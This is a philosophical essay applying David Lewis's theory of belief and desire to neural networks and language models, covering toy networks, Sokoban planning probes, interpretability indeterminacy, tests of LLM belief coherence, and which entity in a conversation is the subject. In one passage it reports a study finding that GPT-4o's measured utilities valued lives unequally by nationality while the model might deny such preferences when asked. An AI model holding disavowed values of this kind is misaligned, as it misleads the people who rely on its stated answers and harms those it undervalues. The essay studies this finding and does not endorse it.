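The coin-indifferent assignment gives the network only a desire to press, so accepting and declining the bet are equally good to it. Lewis's formula allows ties, so this assignment still fits, but it doesn't explain why the network bets only when the lamp is lit. To explain that, the interpreter has to add a second desire, to bet when the lamp is lit and not otherwise. The money-seeking and money-losing assignments each explain both acts with one desire.

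It's not clear that Lewis's constraints favor this economy. Fit doesn't, because U only assigns a score to each possible world and isn't divided into separate desires. The number of desires also depends on our vocabulary, since "saying yes to things when the lamp is lit" would cover both acts. The only principle from 1974 that favors simplicity is generativity, which concerns the meanings of sentences. The best case for economy comes from common sense. If someone buys boots, studies a map and books a mountain hut, we conclude that they want to go hiking, not that they have three unrelated desires. Lewis could reasonably have recognized this as something people had believed all along, but as a modest presumption rather than a strict rule.

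Both outputs read the same hidden unit, so forcing that unit to 1 changes both acts together, as it should if one belief lies behind both. A network with a separate hidden unit for each output would behave identically, but forcing one of its units to 1 would change only one act. The shared wiring doesn't single out one explanation, though, because the coin-indifferent network would also have one belief behind both acts, namely that the lamp is lit.

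The wiring also gives some support to the view that the machine has separate desires. Each output has its own weight of 4, and an experimenter could change the betting weight to −4 without touching the other. The machine would then still press when the lamp was lit but would bet only when it was unlit. If a single desire for money produced both acts, we might expect one change to redirect both. An interpreter who gives content only to the whole system can ignore this, but then they shouldn't count the shared unit as evidence either.

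The money-losing assignment survives because the bet has even stakes. Suppose the bet instead won 20 units if there was a coin and lost 1 if there wasn't. With the lamp unlit, a money-seeking network should accept, since its expected gain is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 units. A money-losing network, which is 90 percent confident of a coin when the lamp is unlit, should decline. But if the network accepts, we could still interpret it as money-losing by adding the strange belief that the machine has swapped the two stakes, as with the price display.

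### A lookup table and a planner

Two programs can differ inside by much more than a shared unit. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a grid, pushing boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. One program might plan by working out where its moves lead. Another might store a move for every possible sequence of boards and look it up. With seven kinds of square on an 8 × 8 grid, there are up to 7^64 arrangements, or about 10^54, so nobody could build the table. But we can still ask whether the lookup program would have the same attitudes as the planner if both always made the same moves.

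On the interpretivist reading of Lewis, a lookup table that makes the same moves as a planner would have the same beliefs and desires, given the same history. Lewis's later view allows the internal difference between them to matter, but his focus on whole systems makes it hard to say how. For each history of boards, the table has a total state, which is its place in the table. New evidence moves it to another state, and each state causes the same move as the planner's corresponding state. If only whole states have content, fit requires assigning the same (C, U) to both.

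To tell the planner from the table, the interpreter has to look at smaller states. Elliott's account of fit allows this because it includes intentions, which come between a system of beliefs and desires and the behavior. Early in a level, a planner could enter a state that later makes it push a certain box to the left. Changing that state would alter many later moves in a way that made sense as a change of plan, whereas changing one entry in the table would alter one response. It is plausibly part of common-sense psychology that a change of mind affects many of a person's later actions in this way. If so, there is more reason to attribute beliefs and intentions to the planner than to the table. This conclusion assumes that the smaller states have contents, and Lewis left open whether they do.

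### A network that plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found states of this kind in a real network, which had learned Sokoban by trial and error over 250 million moves. "Model-free" means that the network's designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its moves. It has three layers with memory, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

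The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. A probe that read only the network's 32 numbers for a square did far better than one that read the same square on the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow from both ends at once, and in some examples the network dropped a route that couldn't work and formed another. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, its inner routes better predicted its later actions.

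They then changed the player's route in levels designed with a short path and a long one. They added the probe's "never" pattern to the squares on the short path and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 percent when they added random patterns of similar size. Redirecting a box worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random patterns.

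The probes might create some of the structure they seem to find. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reduces this worry for networks of the same type, because it reads the plan from particular sets of activations without training a probe. It also examines the weights that act on those activations to explain how the planning works.

Together, these studies make a good case that the network contains states that are about later moves and help cause them. Calling these states a plan is a stronger claim. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their interventions directly support the claim about influence. Their evidence for evaluation, which they call suggestive, is mostly examples of the network abandoning poor routes.

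The "never" pattern could also be interpreted in several ways. After the intervention, the network might intend not to use the short path, believe that it is blocked, or dislike the squares along it. Any of these would make the player take the long way round. The probes can't distinguish between them, because the researchers trained them to predict what the player would do, not why.

No one decoded a goal either. The network would take the same routes whether it wanted the boxes on the targets or wanted the level to be over, because a level ends when the last box is in place. The first desire is the natural one to attribute because it matches the rules of the game.

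The experiments weaken one rival, the Sokoban version of the coin-indifferent assignment, on which the network simply likes each move it makes in each position. If so, it would be odd for its present move to depend on internal states that represent squares it won't reach for some time. The experiments therefore favor desires for outcomes over desires for individual moves, but they don't settle which outcomes the network desires.

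### Different explanations of the same network

A planner's inner workings can help with interpretation only if we can say what they are. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether only one mechanistic explanation of a network meets the usual standards. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The network was small enough for them to search its parts exhaustively.

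They found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest. Each part had an average of 535.8 consistent ways of reading its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two algorithms and looked for places where the network implemented them. Both algorithms fit perfectly, and they found 159 such places altogether.

One unit can have two readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when only one is on, and 2 when both are on. The unit computes "at least one is on" if we count anything above 0.5 as "yes", but "both are on" if we count only values above 1.5.

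As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from parts of the network rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring explanations that used the fewest components didn't narrow them to one. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four. The second output had a similar effect on the lamp-and-coin network, making one assignment less attractive by giving the same unit a larger role.

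Lewis could reply that these explanations needn't compete. The weights determine all the causal relations among the units, and if two parts of a network can each perform the same function alone, a full account will mention both. This is a good reply about mechanism, but an interpreter must still decide whether a unit represents "at least one is on" or "both are on", or accept that it carries both pieces of information.

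For Lewis's purposes, Méloux and colleagues also undercounted explanations, because they treated those that differed only by swapping 0 and 1 as the same. That is sensible for logic gates, where the labels are a convention. But in the lamp-and-coin network, swapping the hidden unit's two values turns "coin" into "no coin", which distinguishes the money-seeking assignment from the money-losing one.

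### Whether only simple mappings count

Allowing only simple ways of matching activations to the steps of an algorithm might reduce the number of explanations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why some restriction is necessary. Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by replacing some of its activations with the values they would have on a different input. They count it as evidence of a match if the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

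Two of the assumptions explain most of the result. Every layer keeps all the information about the input, and some pattern of activations in every layer leads to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's steps itself, and choose activations that give the right answer.

Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. When they allowed only linear mappings, which rotate or reflect the space of activations without bending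 it, the match was close to perfect only for a fully trained model.

So requiring simple mappings separates a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't. Lewis can reject the most complicated mappings for a different reason, since activation patterns that share only their place in a researcher's mapping are a poor candidate for a single state with a typical cause and effect.

But it's hard to say how simple a mapping must be. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, so a strict limit on complexity could miss states that the network has. They see no principled way to trade a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy. The interpreter can't get a cutoff from common sense either, because people have no everyday views about how simple such mappings should be.

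Requiring simple mappings also leaves many interpretations tied. Méloux and colleagues used mappings that only divided each unit's activations into ranges, and still found thousands of interpretations. In the lamp-and-coin network, mapping h to "coin" is exactly as simple as mapping it to "lamp lit", and mapping it to "no coin" only reverses the sign.

### Which part is the preference

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards applies to subjects whose behavior we know completely. Armstrong has also argued that access to the internals doesn't by itself remove the problem, because we still need assumptions about which parts of the mechanism are preferences.

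In the lamp-and-coin network, for example, the output is 4 × h, and nothing in the arithmetic marks either factor as the desire. We could say that h measures how much the network wants to press and that the weight of 4 makes it act on what it wants. But 4 × h equals (−4) × (−h), so we could also say that −h measures how much it wants to press and that a weight of −4 makes it do the opposite. A network built the second way, with a hidden unit equal to 1 − 2x and an output weight of −4, would behave identically, and its arithmetic wouldn't identify the desire either.

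The same question arises for people. Someone with a complete map of a smoker's brain would still have to decide whether the state that makes the smoker reach for a cigarette is a desire or an interference with the smoker's real desires.

Lewis's causal definition of desire rules out the reading with −4 in both versions, just as it ruled out the planner that always picks the worst option. Armstrong is still right that this definition comes from a theory of what desires are, not from the weights. Even with this definition, we can tell only that the network wants to press when h is 1, not whether it wants to because it expects a coin, because it expects no coin, or just because the lamp is lit.

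### Mechanism and behavior

Chalmers is fairly optimistic about finding a network's attitudes by combining probes with interventions. One of his examples is a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could use a probe to tell which tile was on a given square. When they changed the activations for a black tile to those for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. He thinks this is stronger evidence than correlation alone that the network represents the board.

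Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are more doubtful. They object to concluding that a network has a belief, desire or intention because one of its inner states matches a list of that attitude's features. They point out that the Othello results look very different depending on whether researchers classify the tiles as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe that seems to detect truth might be detecting what experts widely believe, if the two coincide in most of the training examples.

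Friedman and Duede worry mainly that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is telling the truth while privately doubting it. Both states guide behavior, and both have to be fairly consistent with the person's other attitudes. We tell them apart by changing the circumstances, since belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. So Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with behavior across many settings and use it to guide the search for mechanisms.

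Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intention. Some researchers found that a language model writing a rhyming couplet had an inner state for the planned last word, such as "hat", but also kept its line compatible with "cat". This could mean that the model wasn't really committed to "hat", or that it was planning sensibly, since people often carry out a plan in a way that keeps a fallback open. Friedman and Duede think that examining the inner state in isolation can't settle which is right.

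One of Chalmers's own examples supports them. Researchers edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change spread to some related outputs, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method hasn't revealed a robust representation of the fact. The researchers had to test a wider range of behavior to find that out.

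The disagreement matters less for Lewis's question than for practical research. Lewis's physical facts include what a network would do in every setting, so an interpreter who knows them doesn't need to choose between mechanism and behavior.

But if Lewis is right about inner states, behavior can't settle everything. From behavior alone, however varied the settings, researchers couldn't distinguish the Sokoban planner from a lookup table that made the same moves, or tell what state a damaged network was in if its output never changed. Friedman and Duede could accept this, because they think researchers can predict what a language model will do, or decide when to trust it, without knowing whether it has beliefs. In one study they describe, language models changed both their stated opinions and their choices after reading or arguing about a topic. They consider this finding useful for deciding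 how to deploy such models, even if the models have no beliefs.

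## Whether language models are coherent enough to be assigned beliefs and desires

The lamp-and-coin network is so regular that several assignments of beliefs and desires fit it perfectly. A large language model could have the opposite problem, because it answers so many different questions that perhaps no sensible assignment fits all its answers. For example, a model might put the probability of an event at 60 percent and then turn down a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. By its own estimate, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. If most of its answers clashed like this, it would have no correct assignment, and we couldn't ask whether the correct one was unique.

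### How rational a subject has to be

Lewis didn't expect anyone to be free of such clashes. In letters that Elliott quotes, he called decision theory a good account of the standards people would like to meet, but said meeting them takes enormous memory and calculation, so people take shortcuts. He took common-sense psychology to be a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality", which predicts only that people will be modestly rational.

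The right interpretation isn't always the one that makes the subject most rational. Suppose Karl adds up a restaurant bill and gets the total wrong. An interpreter could make him out to be perfectly rational by assuming he wanted to write that number. But Lewis warned against over-rationalizing, and we ordinarily expect people to make mistakes in arithmetic.

The same leeway applies to a subject's inner states, which only have to play the common-sense roles closely enough, and more closely than any other states do. Lewis never said how close is close enough. Elliott explains that Lewis thought common-sense psychology was roughly true of people in most actual cases, so an exact cutoff would matter only in rare or far-fetched ones. That was reasonable for people, but borderline cases may be common among language models.

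If no states in a model come close enough to playing the roles of belief and desire, the model has no beliefs or desires. This differs from the case where several assignments are equally correct. Lewis defined belief and desire together, so it would be hard for a model to have one without the other. A state that followed the evidence perfectly but never combined with anything like a desire to produce action would be missing half the role of a belief.

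It is hard to show that no set of beliefs and desires fits a model's choices. Suppose a model chooses A over B under one wording of a question and B over A under another. An interpreter can always say that the model cares about the wording, just as the coin-indifferent network cares about the lamp. To call the choices incoherent, we have to assume that the model doesn't want things to depend on wording. The assumption is sensible, but it comes from Lewis's presumption in favor of intelligible desires, not from the choices.

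### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case. They used nine models, from the small open model Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age, weight and salt intake from a US health survey.
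- Whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given the transcript so far of a game between language models.
- Whether the average result of a social science experiment was higher under one condition than under another, given a full description of both.

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, such as a patient having a disease, and took the answer as a number, a point on a five-point scale or a choice of five ranges. One asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, without stating the stakes. The other twelve asked for the same decision and stated the stakes in one of three ways. For example, a prompt could instruct the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10 percent, offer a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise, or state that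 missing a case was nine times as bad as a needless screening. These three prompts are equivalent for a subject that maximizes expected value. Smolin and Wilder also used thresholds of 5, 20 and 33.3 percent, and adjusted the bets and the relative badness of the errors to match. A coherent model with a degree of belief of 0.15 that the patient has the disease should therefore choose to screen at 5 and 10 percent but not at 20 or 33.3 percent, however the prompt describes the stakes.

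They assumed that the inferred degree of belief, z, affects each decision according to a simple rule:

log-odds of saying yes = a + b × (log-odds of z)

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b separately for each prompt and required b to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The model's effective threshold is the point where the log-odds of z is −a/b, at which it is equally likely to say yes or no. They also assumed that the probabilities a model states are scattered around z. Without restrictions like these, the result would be trivial, because a single number can encode any behavior if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough.

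After estimating these rules on one set of cases, they took new cases, hid the thirteen decisions, and predicted them from the three likelihood answers, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions partly by how often a pair of cases was put in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the single number accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the hidden answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. The decisions of strong models came close to switching from no to yes at a definite degree of belief, while those of weak models drifted noisily toward yes.

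Smolin and Wilder then ran a harder test, predicting kinds of decision they had not used to estimate the rules. They estimated the rules from two of the three ways of stating the stakes and predicted answers to the third, or from two domains and predicted the third, or both at once. They now took each threshold from the prompt instead of estimating it. For the most capable models, the predictions still ordered cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. The success with the most capable models is better evidence of belief than the original test, because sixteen unrelated habits of answering would give no reason to expect accurate predictions for a new kind of decision.

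Giving each case a second number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. This is evidence against the answers also depending on another attitude that varies from case to case, such as a greater concern for older patients. But it doesn't rule out an attitude that is the same in every case, because the estimate of *a* for each prompt would already include its effect.

The weaker models also showed framing effects. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to accept an equivalent decision worded differently. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be rational if the models dislike risk, so an interpreter could attribute either faulty reasoning or an extra desire to them. The two suggest that weaker models can have degrees of belief that don't work like probabilities. In the strongest models, these effects largely disappeared, and a single stated probability predicted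 a model's other answers over 90 percent as well as all the remaining answers combined did.

A language model's belief can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case they sampled five separate passages of reasoning, and after each passage they asked for a probability five times. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the passages. Predictions were usually better when they used answers that followed the same passage, although answers that followed a different one still helped. (This bears on whether the beliefs belong to the model or to a single run of it.)

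The reasoning contained no new facts about the patient or the game, so an ideal reasoner wouldn't have needed it. But people also change their minds by thinking, which near-enough rationality allows. Lewis assigned attitudes to a subject's total state at a given moment, so a model can have different beliefs after different passages without contradicting itself.

### What the prompts already settle

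Of the sixteen prompts in each domain, twelve state the stakes, three ask only about likelihood, and only one leaves the model to supply its own values. So Smolin and Wilder measured belief while holding desire fixed, which suited their purpose, but they didn't test whether a model's behavior determines its beliefs and desires together.

Suppose a model recommends screening exactly when it reports a probability of at least 0.1. If it believes what it reports, it treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless screening, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. But if its degree of belief is 0.25 when it reports 0.1, it treats a missed case as only three times as bad, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

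The varying stakes rule out some perverse assignments. A subject that wanted to lose points would prefer a bet that wins two points to one that wins nineteen, whatever its degree of belief, while a coherent model prefers the bet that wins nineteen. The usual defense of such an assignment, adding a belief that the stakes are swapped, would work here only if we also reversed the model's opinion of the patient.

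A more basic assumption is that the answers mean what they would mean in English. Smolin and Wilder used the reported probabilities to determine the scale of z and which end of it represents certainty. In Lewis's preferred order of work, the interpreter isn't yet entitled to assume this. But to show that a model has beliefs, we need only one assignment of beliefs and desires that fits well enough, and reading the answers as English gives us one for the strong models. The assigned desires can be simple, because a model that wanted to do what the prompt asked would act on whatever stakes the prompt described.

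### Measured preferences

Other researchers have tried to measure what models prefer when nobody tells them what to want. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. They then looked for a utility for each outcome that would reproduce the choices. To allow for inconsistency, they treated each utility as a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

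Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the standard function for turning such a ratio into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows relative to the spread.

Such utilities fit the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

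Some of the values were disturbing. The utilities of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. An interpreter has to decide whether the denial is insincere, whether it is mistaken, or whether the choices don't express a desire about lives at all.

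The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems. Many pairs are easy, since almost any sensible writer would rank a devastating asteroid impact below receiving a kayak. Mazeika and colleagues also presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent, and its inconsistency wouldn't produce any cycles.

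*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found the same orderliness in newer models. Utilities estimated from some choices predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the others across seven models and four topics. But the paper also reports that the outcomes the models preferred failed to work as incentives. For Lewis, this matters more than an orderly ranking, because a state that ranks outcomes but doesn't lead the subject to bring about the ones it ranks highly isn't playing the role of desire.

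The effect of wording depends on what researchers reword. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording without redescribing the choice itself. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options and asked "Which of these choices would you select?" in place of "Which option do you prefer?" The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, stayed much the same.

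*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which an individual's interest conflicts with the group's. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose one of the two options 4.3 percent of the time when the wording stressed individual risk and 68.8 percent when it stressed cooperation. The size of the shift varied considerably between model families.

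A shift like this may be rational. The result of a vote depends on what other voters do, and if they read the same cooperative wording, it may be reasonable to expect more cooperation from them. In that case the wording changes the model's beliefs, and its desires can stay the same. But if wording has similar effects on choices whose results don't depend on anyone else, the interpreter has to attribute either poor reasoning or a desire about wording to the model.

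Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found serious limitations in the survey methods that researchers currently use to study models' values. *Randomness, Not Representation* examined whether a model's apparent agreement with a particular culture is a stable property of the model or a product of how researchers ask, and whether agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others.

There is currently better evidence that strong models have coherent beliefs than that they have coherent desires of their own. The experiments also tend to test the two separately. Smolin and Wilder usually told the models the payoffs, and Mazeika and colleagues often told them the probabilities, as in "a 50 percent chance of $100". Some of the gambles in *Utility Engineering* come closer to testing both together, because the model has to supply the probabilities. For instance, a model's utility for a Democrat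 winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates winning. But Jeffrey's theory shows that even a complete set of preferences can leave credences and values undetermined.

Lewis would also want evidence about inner states. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's utilities from its activations, and in larger models the probes were almost as accurate as utilities estimated directly from choices. So the activations contain information about those utilities, but a probe alone can't show that the model uses this information when it chooses.

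### The dispute over whether language models have attitudes

Smolin and Wilder took their standard from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. In a 2025 paper, Goldstein and Lederman described interpretationism, their name for the interpretivist view, as the claim that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder don't say whether this view is correct, and they accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

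In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) take "well enough" to mean that the predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts almost nothing, since we have no independent way of telling when the apple has that desire. Attributing beliefs to a language model can be more useful. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like, it might answer that Lu teaches students and reads French. We could in principle explain this answer from the weights and training data, but it is far easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history.

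Attributing beliefs to a model can help us predict its answers even when it makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will also place Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald add that if a model's answers were radically inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's strong models are far more consistent than that. One number per case is easy to work with, and we can use it to predict new kinds of decision.

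Lederman and Mahowald also consider the names that models invent to be some evidence that models have intentions. A model can make up the name "Marion Starlight" for the French revolutionary Robespierre and use it throughout a story. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. The model can't have copied the name's reference from its training data, because nobody used the name that way there. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that one could instead deny that the invented name refers to anyone.

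In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) set a standard closer to Lewis's later view, because they require inner representations as well as dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation, including having inner states that carry information about the world, affect behavior and have a structure similar to what they represent. The Othello probes, for example, had an error rate of only 1.7 percent.

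Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. A model's outputs would need to be stable enough that the best explanation of them is that they promote goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive. Their conclusion fits the experiments on preferences. If belief and desire are defined together, as Lewis defines them, doubt about a model's desires also puts its beliefs in doubt. The best candidate for a stable desire may be the desire to do what the prompt asks.

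Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models lack even the simple, unspoken intentions that people need to mean something by their words. If a person says that a bat is stuck in the window, their intention determines whether they mean an animal or sports equipment. They argue that nothing in a language model could settle this, because the model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers in both cases.

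That is true only of the list a model starts with. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates the list using the words that came before. If the conversation has been about caves, the numbers for "bat" will be different by the later layers.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument about training. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistical patterns. A network trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so its outputs depend on the patterns and not on what the words mean. An externalist can reply that the networks' different histories could give their states different contents. Lewis can't say this about narrow content, so he would have to assign both networks the same attitudes and could attribute only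 contents that suit both.

This would still leave the networks with attitudes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that any implicit beliefs language models have are about statistical relations between tokens, and that any implicit intentions they have are to predict the next token. That is also an assignment of beliefs and desires, the one on which the model is a forecaster. When a model writes that Lu reads French, we could say that it believes this and wants to answer the question, or that it believes those words are likely to come next and wants to predict them.

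## The network's kind and charity toward a nonhuman subject

The same weights can produce a helpful assistant in one conversation and a villain in the next. Before deciding what a language model wants, the interpreter has to decide whether both conversations involve the same subject. The interpreter also has to choose a population to compare that subject with, because on Lewis's later view a state's content depends on the role that state typically plays in the subject's kind.

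### The defective calculator

Lewis's postscripts in *Philosophical Papers* (1983) explain kinds with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state of the 58C counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of the state's causes and effects in the machine. A faulty 58C might still enter this state, but without the normal effects. Someone who examined only that calculator would have no reason to think the state stored any number. Lewis says the number is still in the register, because that is what the state amounts to in 58Cs generally.

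Lewis applied this to people. Karl's attitudes come from the scheme that best satisfies the constraints across everyone of his kind, both as they are and as they might have been. Lewis called this a compromise. It lets a mental state occasionally fail to play its usual role, but it also makes Karl's beliefs depend slightly on other people. The failures have to be rare, or the scheme wouldn't be the best one for the kind.

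Lewis admitted that it may be unclear which group is Karl's kind. In an earlier paper, about pain, he suggested four considerations for choosing the relevant population. It might be us, since the concept is ours. It should include the subject, who preferably is not exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. Humanity satisfies all four for an ordinary person, but no population satisfies all four for a network.

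### One network with two kinds

Architecture, meaning the wiring plan without the weights, is too broad to be a useful kind. One network could learn to steer cars while another with the same wiring learned to sort photographs, and the same unit would then have unrelated roles in the two networks.

Copies retrained in the same way from different random starting weights are a better candidate. They may behave alike, but a unit that detects lamps in one copy may do something else in another. Lewis thought that if human brains turned out to differ enormously in their hardware, Karl's kind might include only Karl and his possible counterparts. For a network, the corresponding kind would be one set of weights, considered across all its possible inputs.

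The choice of kind can change which desires we assign to a network. Suppose a factory trains a thousand machines to collect coins. Each has a lamp input x and a coin sensor s, which is 1 if there is a coin, −1 if there isn't, and 0 if the sensor is covered. The hidden unit computes h = 2x − 1 + 3s, and the machine presses its button when h is positive. If the sensor detects a coin, the machine presses even when the lamp is off (x = 0), since −1 + 3 = 2. The lamp affects the result only when the sensor is covered. Under the natural scheme for these machines, a positive h is an expectation of a coin, and the machines desire coins.

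In one machine, a fault has set the sensor's weight to zero. This leaves h = 2x − 1, so the machine's network is the lamp-and-coin network. If its kind is the factory's output, it wants coins, just as the defective calculator has a number in its register. But suppose somebody copies its weights into 10,000 machines in control rooms, where pressing the button acknowledges a warning lamp. If its kind is every machine with those weights, no coins are involved in almost all cases. The natural scheme for that population assigns the machines a desire to press the button when the lamp is lit.

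The calculator example supports defining the kind by the factory's output. If having exactly the same weights defined a kind, a network damaged in this way would always be typical of its kind, and we could never call its weights defective. But the damaged machine, though exceptional among the factory's machines, is ordinary among the copies. Lewis says that when conflicting schemes are equally good, we can attribute only what they agree on. Here that would be a desire to press when the lamp is lit, whether for the coin or for its own sake. He also mentions a "more daring" option of attributing everything that any scheme assigns. The network would then want coins and also want to press for its own sake.

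Even after we settle the kind, typical roles can leave open which state an individual is in. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott imagines six mice with five neurons each, of types a and b. The three with mostly a-type neurons behave in one way, and the three with mostly b-type neurons behave in another. We would naturally say there are two mental states, one for each majority. But if "typically" allows one exception in each group, we can swap any mouse from the first group with any mouse from the second, and each state will still typically cause the right behavior. It is therefore indeterminate which state any particular mouse is in.

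Similarly, we could group the factory's machines by "h is positive, except in machine 17, where h is negative". In a population of a thousand, one swap hardly affects what is typical. Elliott considers two remedies, minimizing the number of exceptions and preferring more natural states, and argues against the first. The second would help here, since a positive h is a much less contrived state than one with an exception for machine 17.

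### Who the subject of a conversation is

With the factory's machines, we at least know which individuals to sort into kinds. It isn't obvious what the individuals are when millions of people talk to one language model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers considers several candidates:

- The model, which is the mathematical function that the architecture and weights define. Chalmers rejects it because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts.
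- A piece of hardware running the model. But successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in different cities, and one chip can process many conversations at once.
- A virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware.
- A thread, which is a series of instances that each take over the conversation's history from the last. Chalmers prefers threads because they can survive a switch to a different model partway through.

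He says these candidates have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which require only that a system's behavior be interpretable in terms of beliefs and desires. Lewis's later standard is more demanding because it requires the inner states to play the right roles.

Inner states are also why Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, prefer virtual instances to threads. As a language model processes each token, it retrieves numbers that it computed for earlier ones. When researchers asked a Claude model for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a pattern of activations for "rabbit" appeared before the line began and then influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". If a different model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words but would have to compute its own numbers from them, and it might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would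 then have two minds in succession. They see no comparable break when the same model moves to a new server, because it usually recomputes almost exactly the same numbers.

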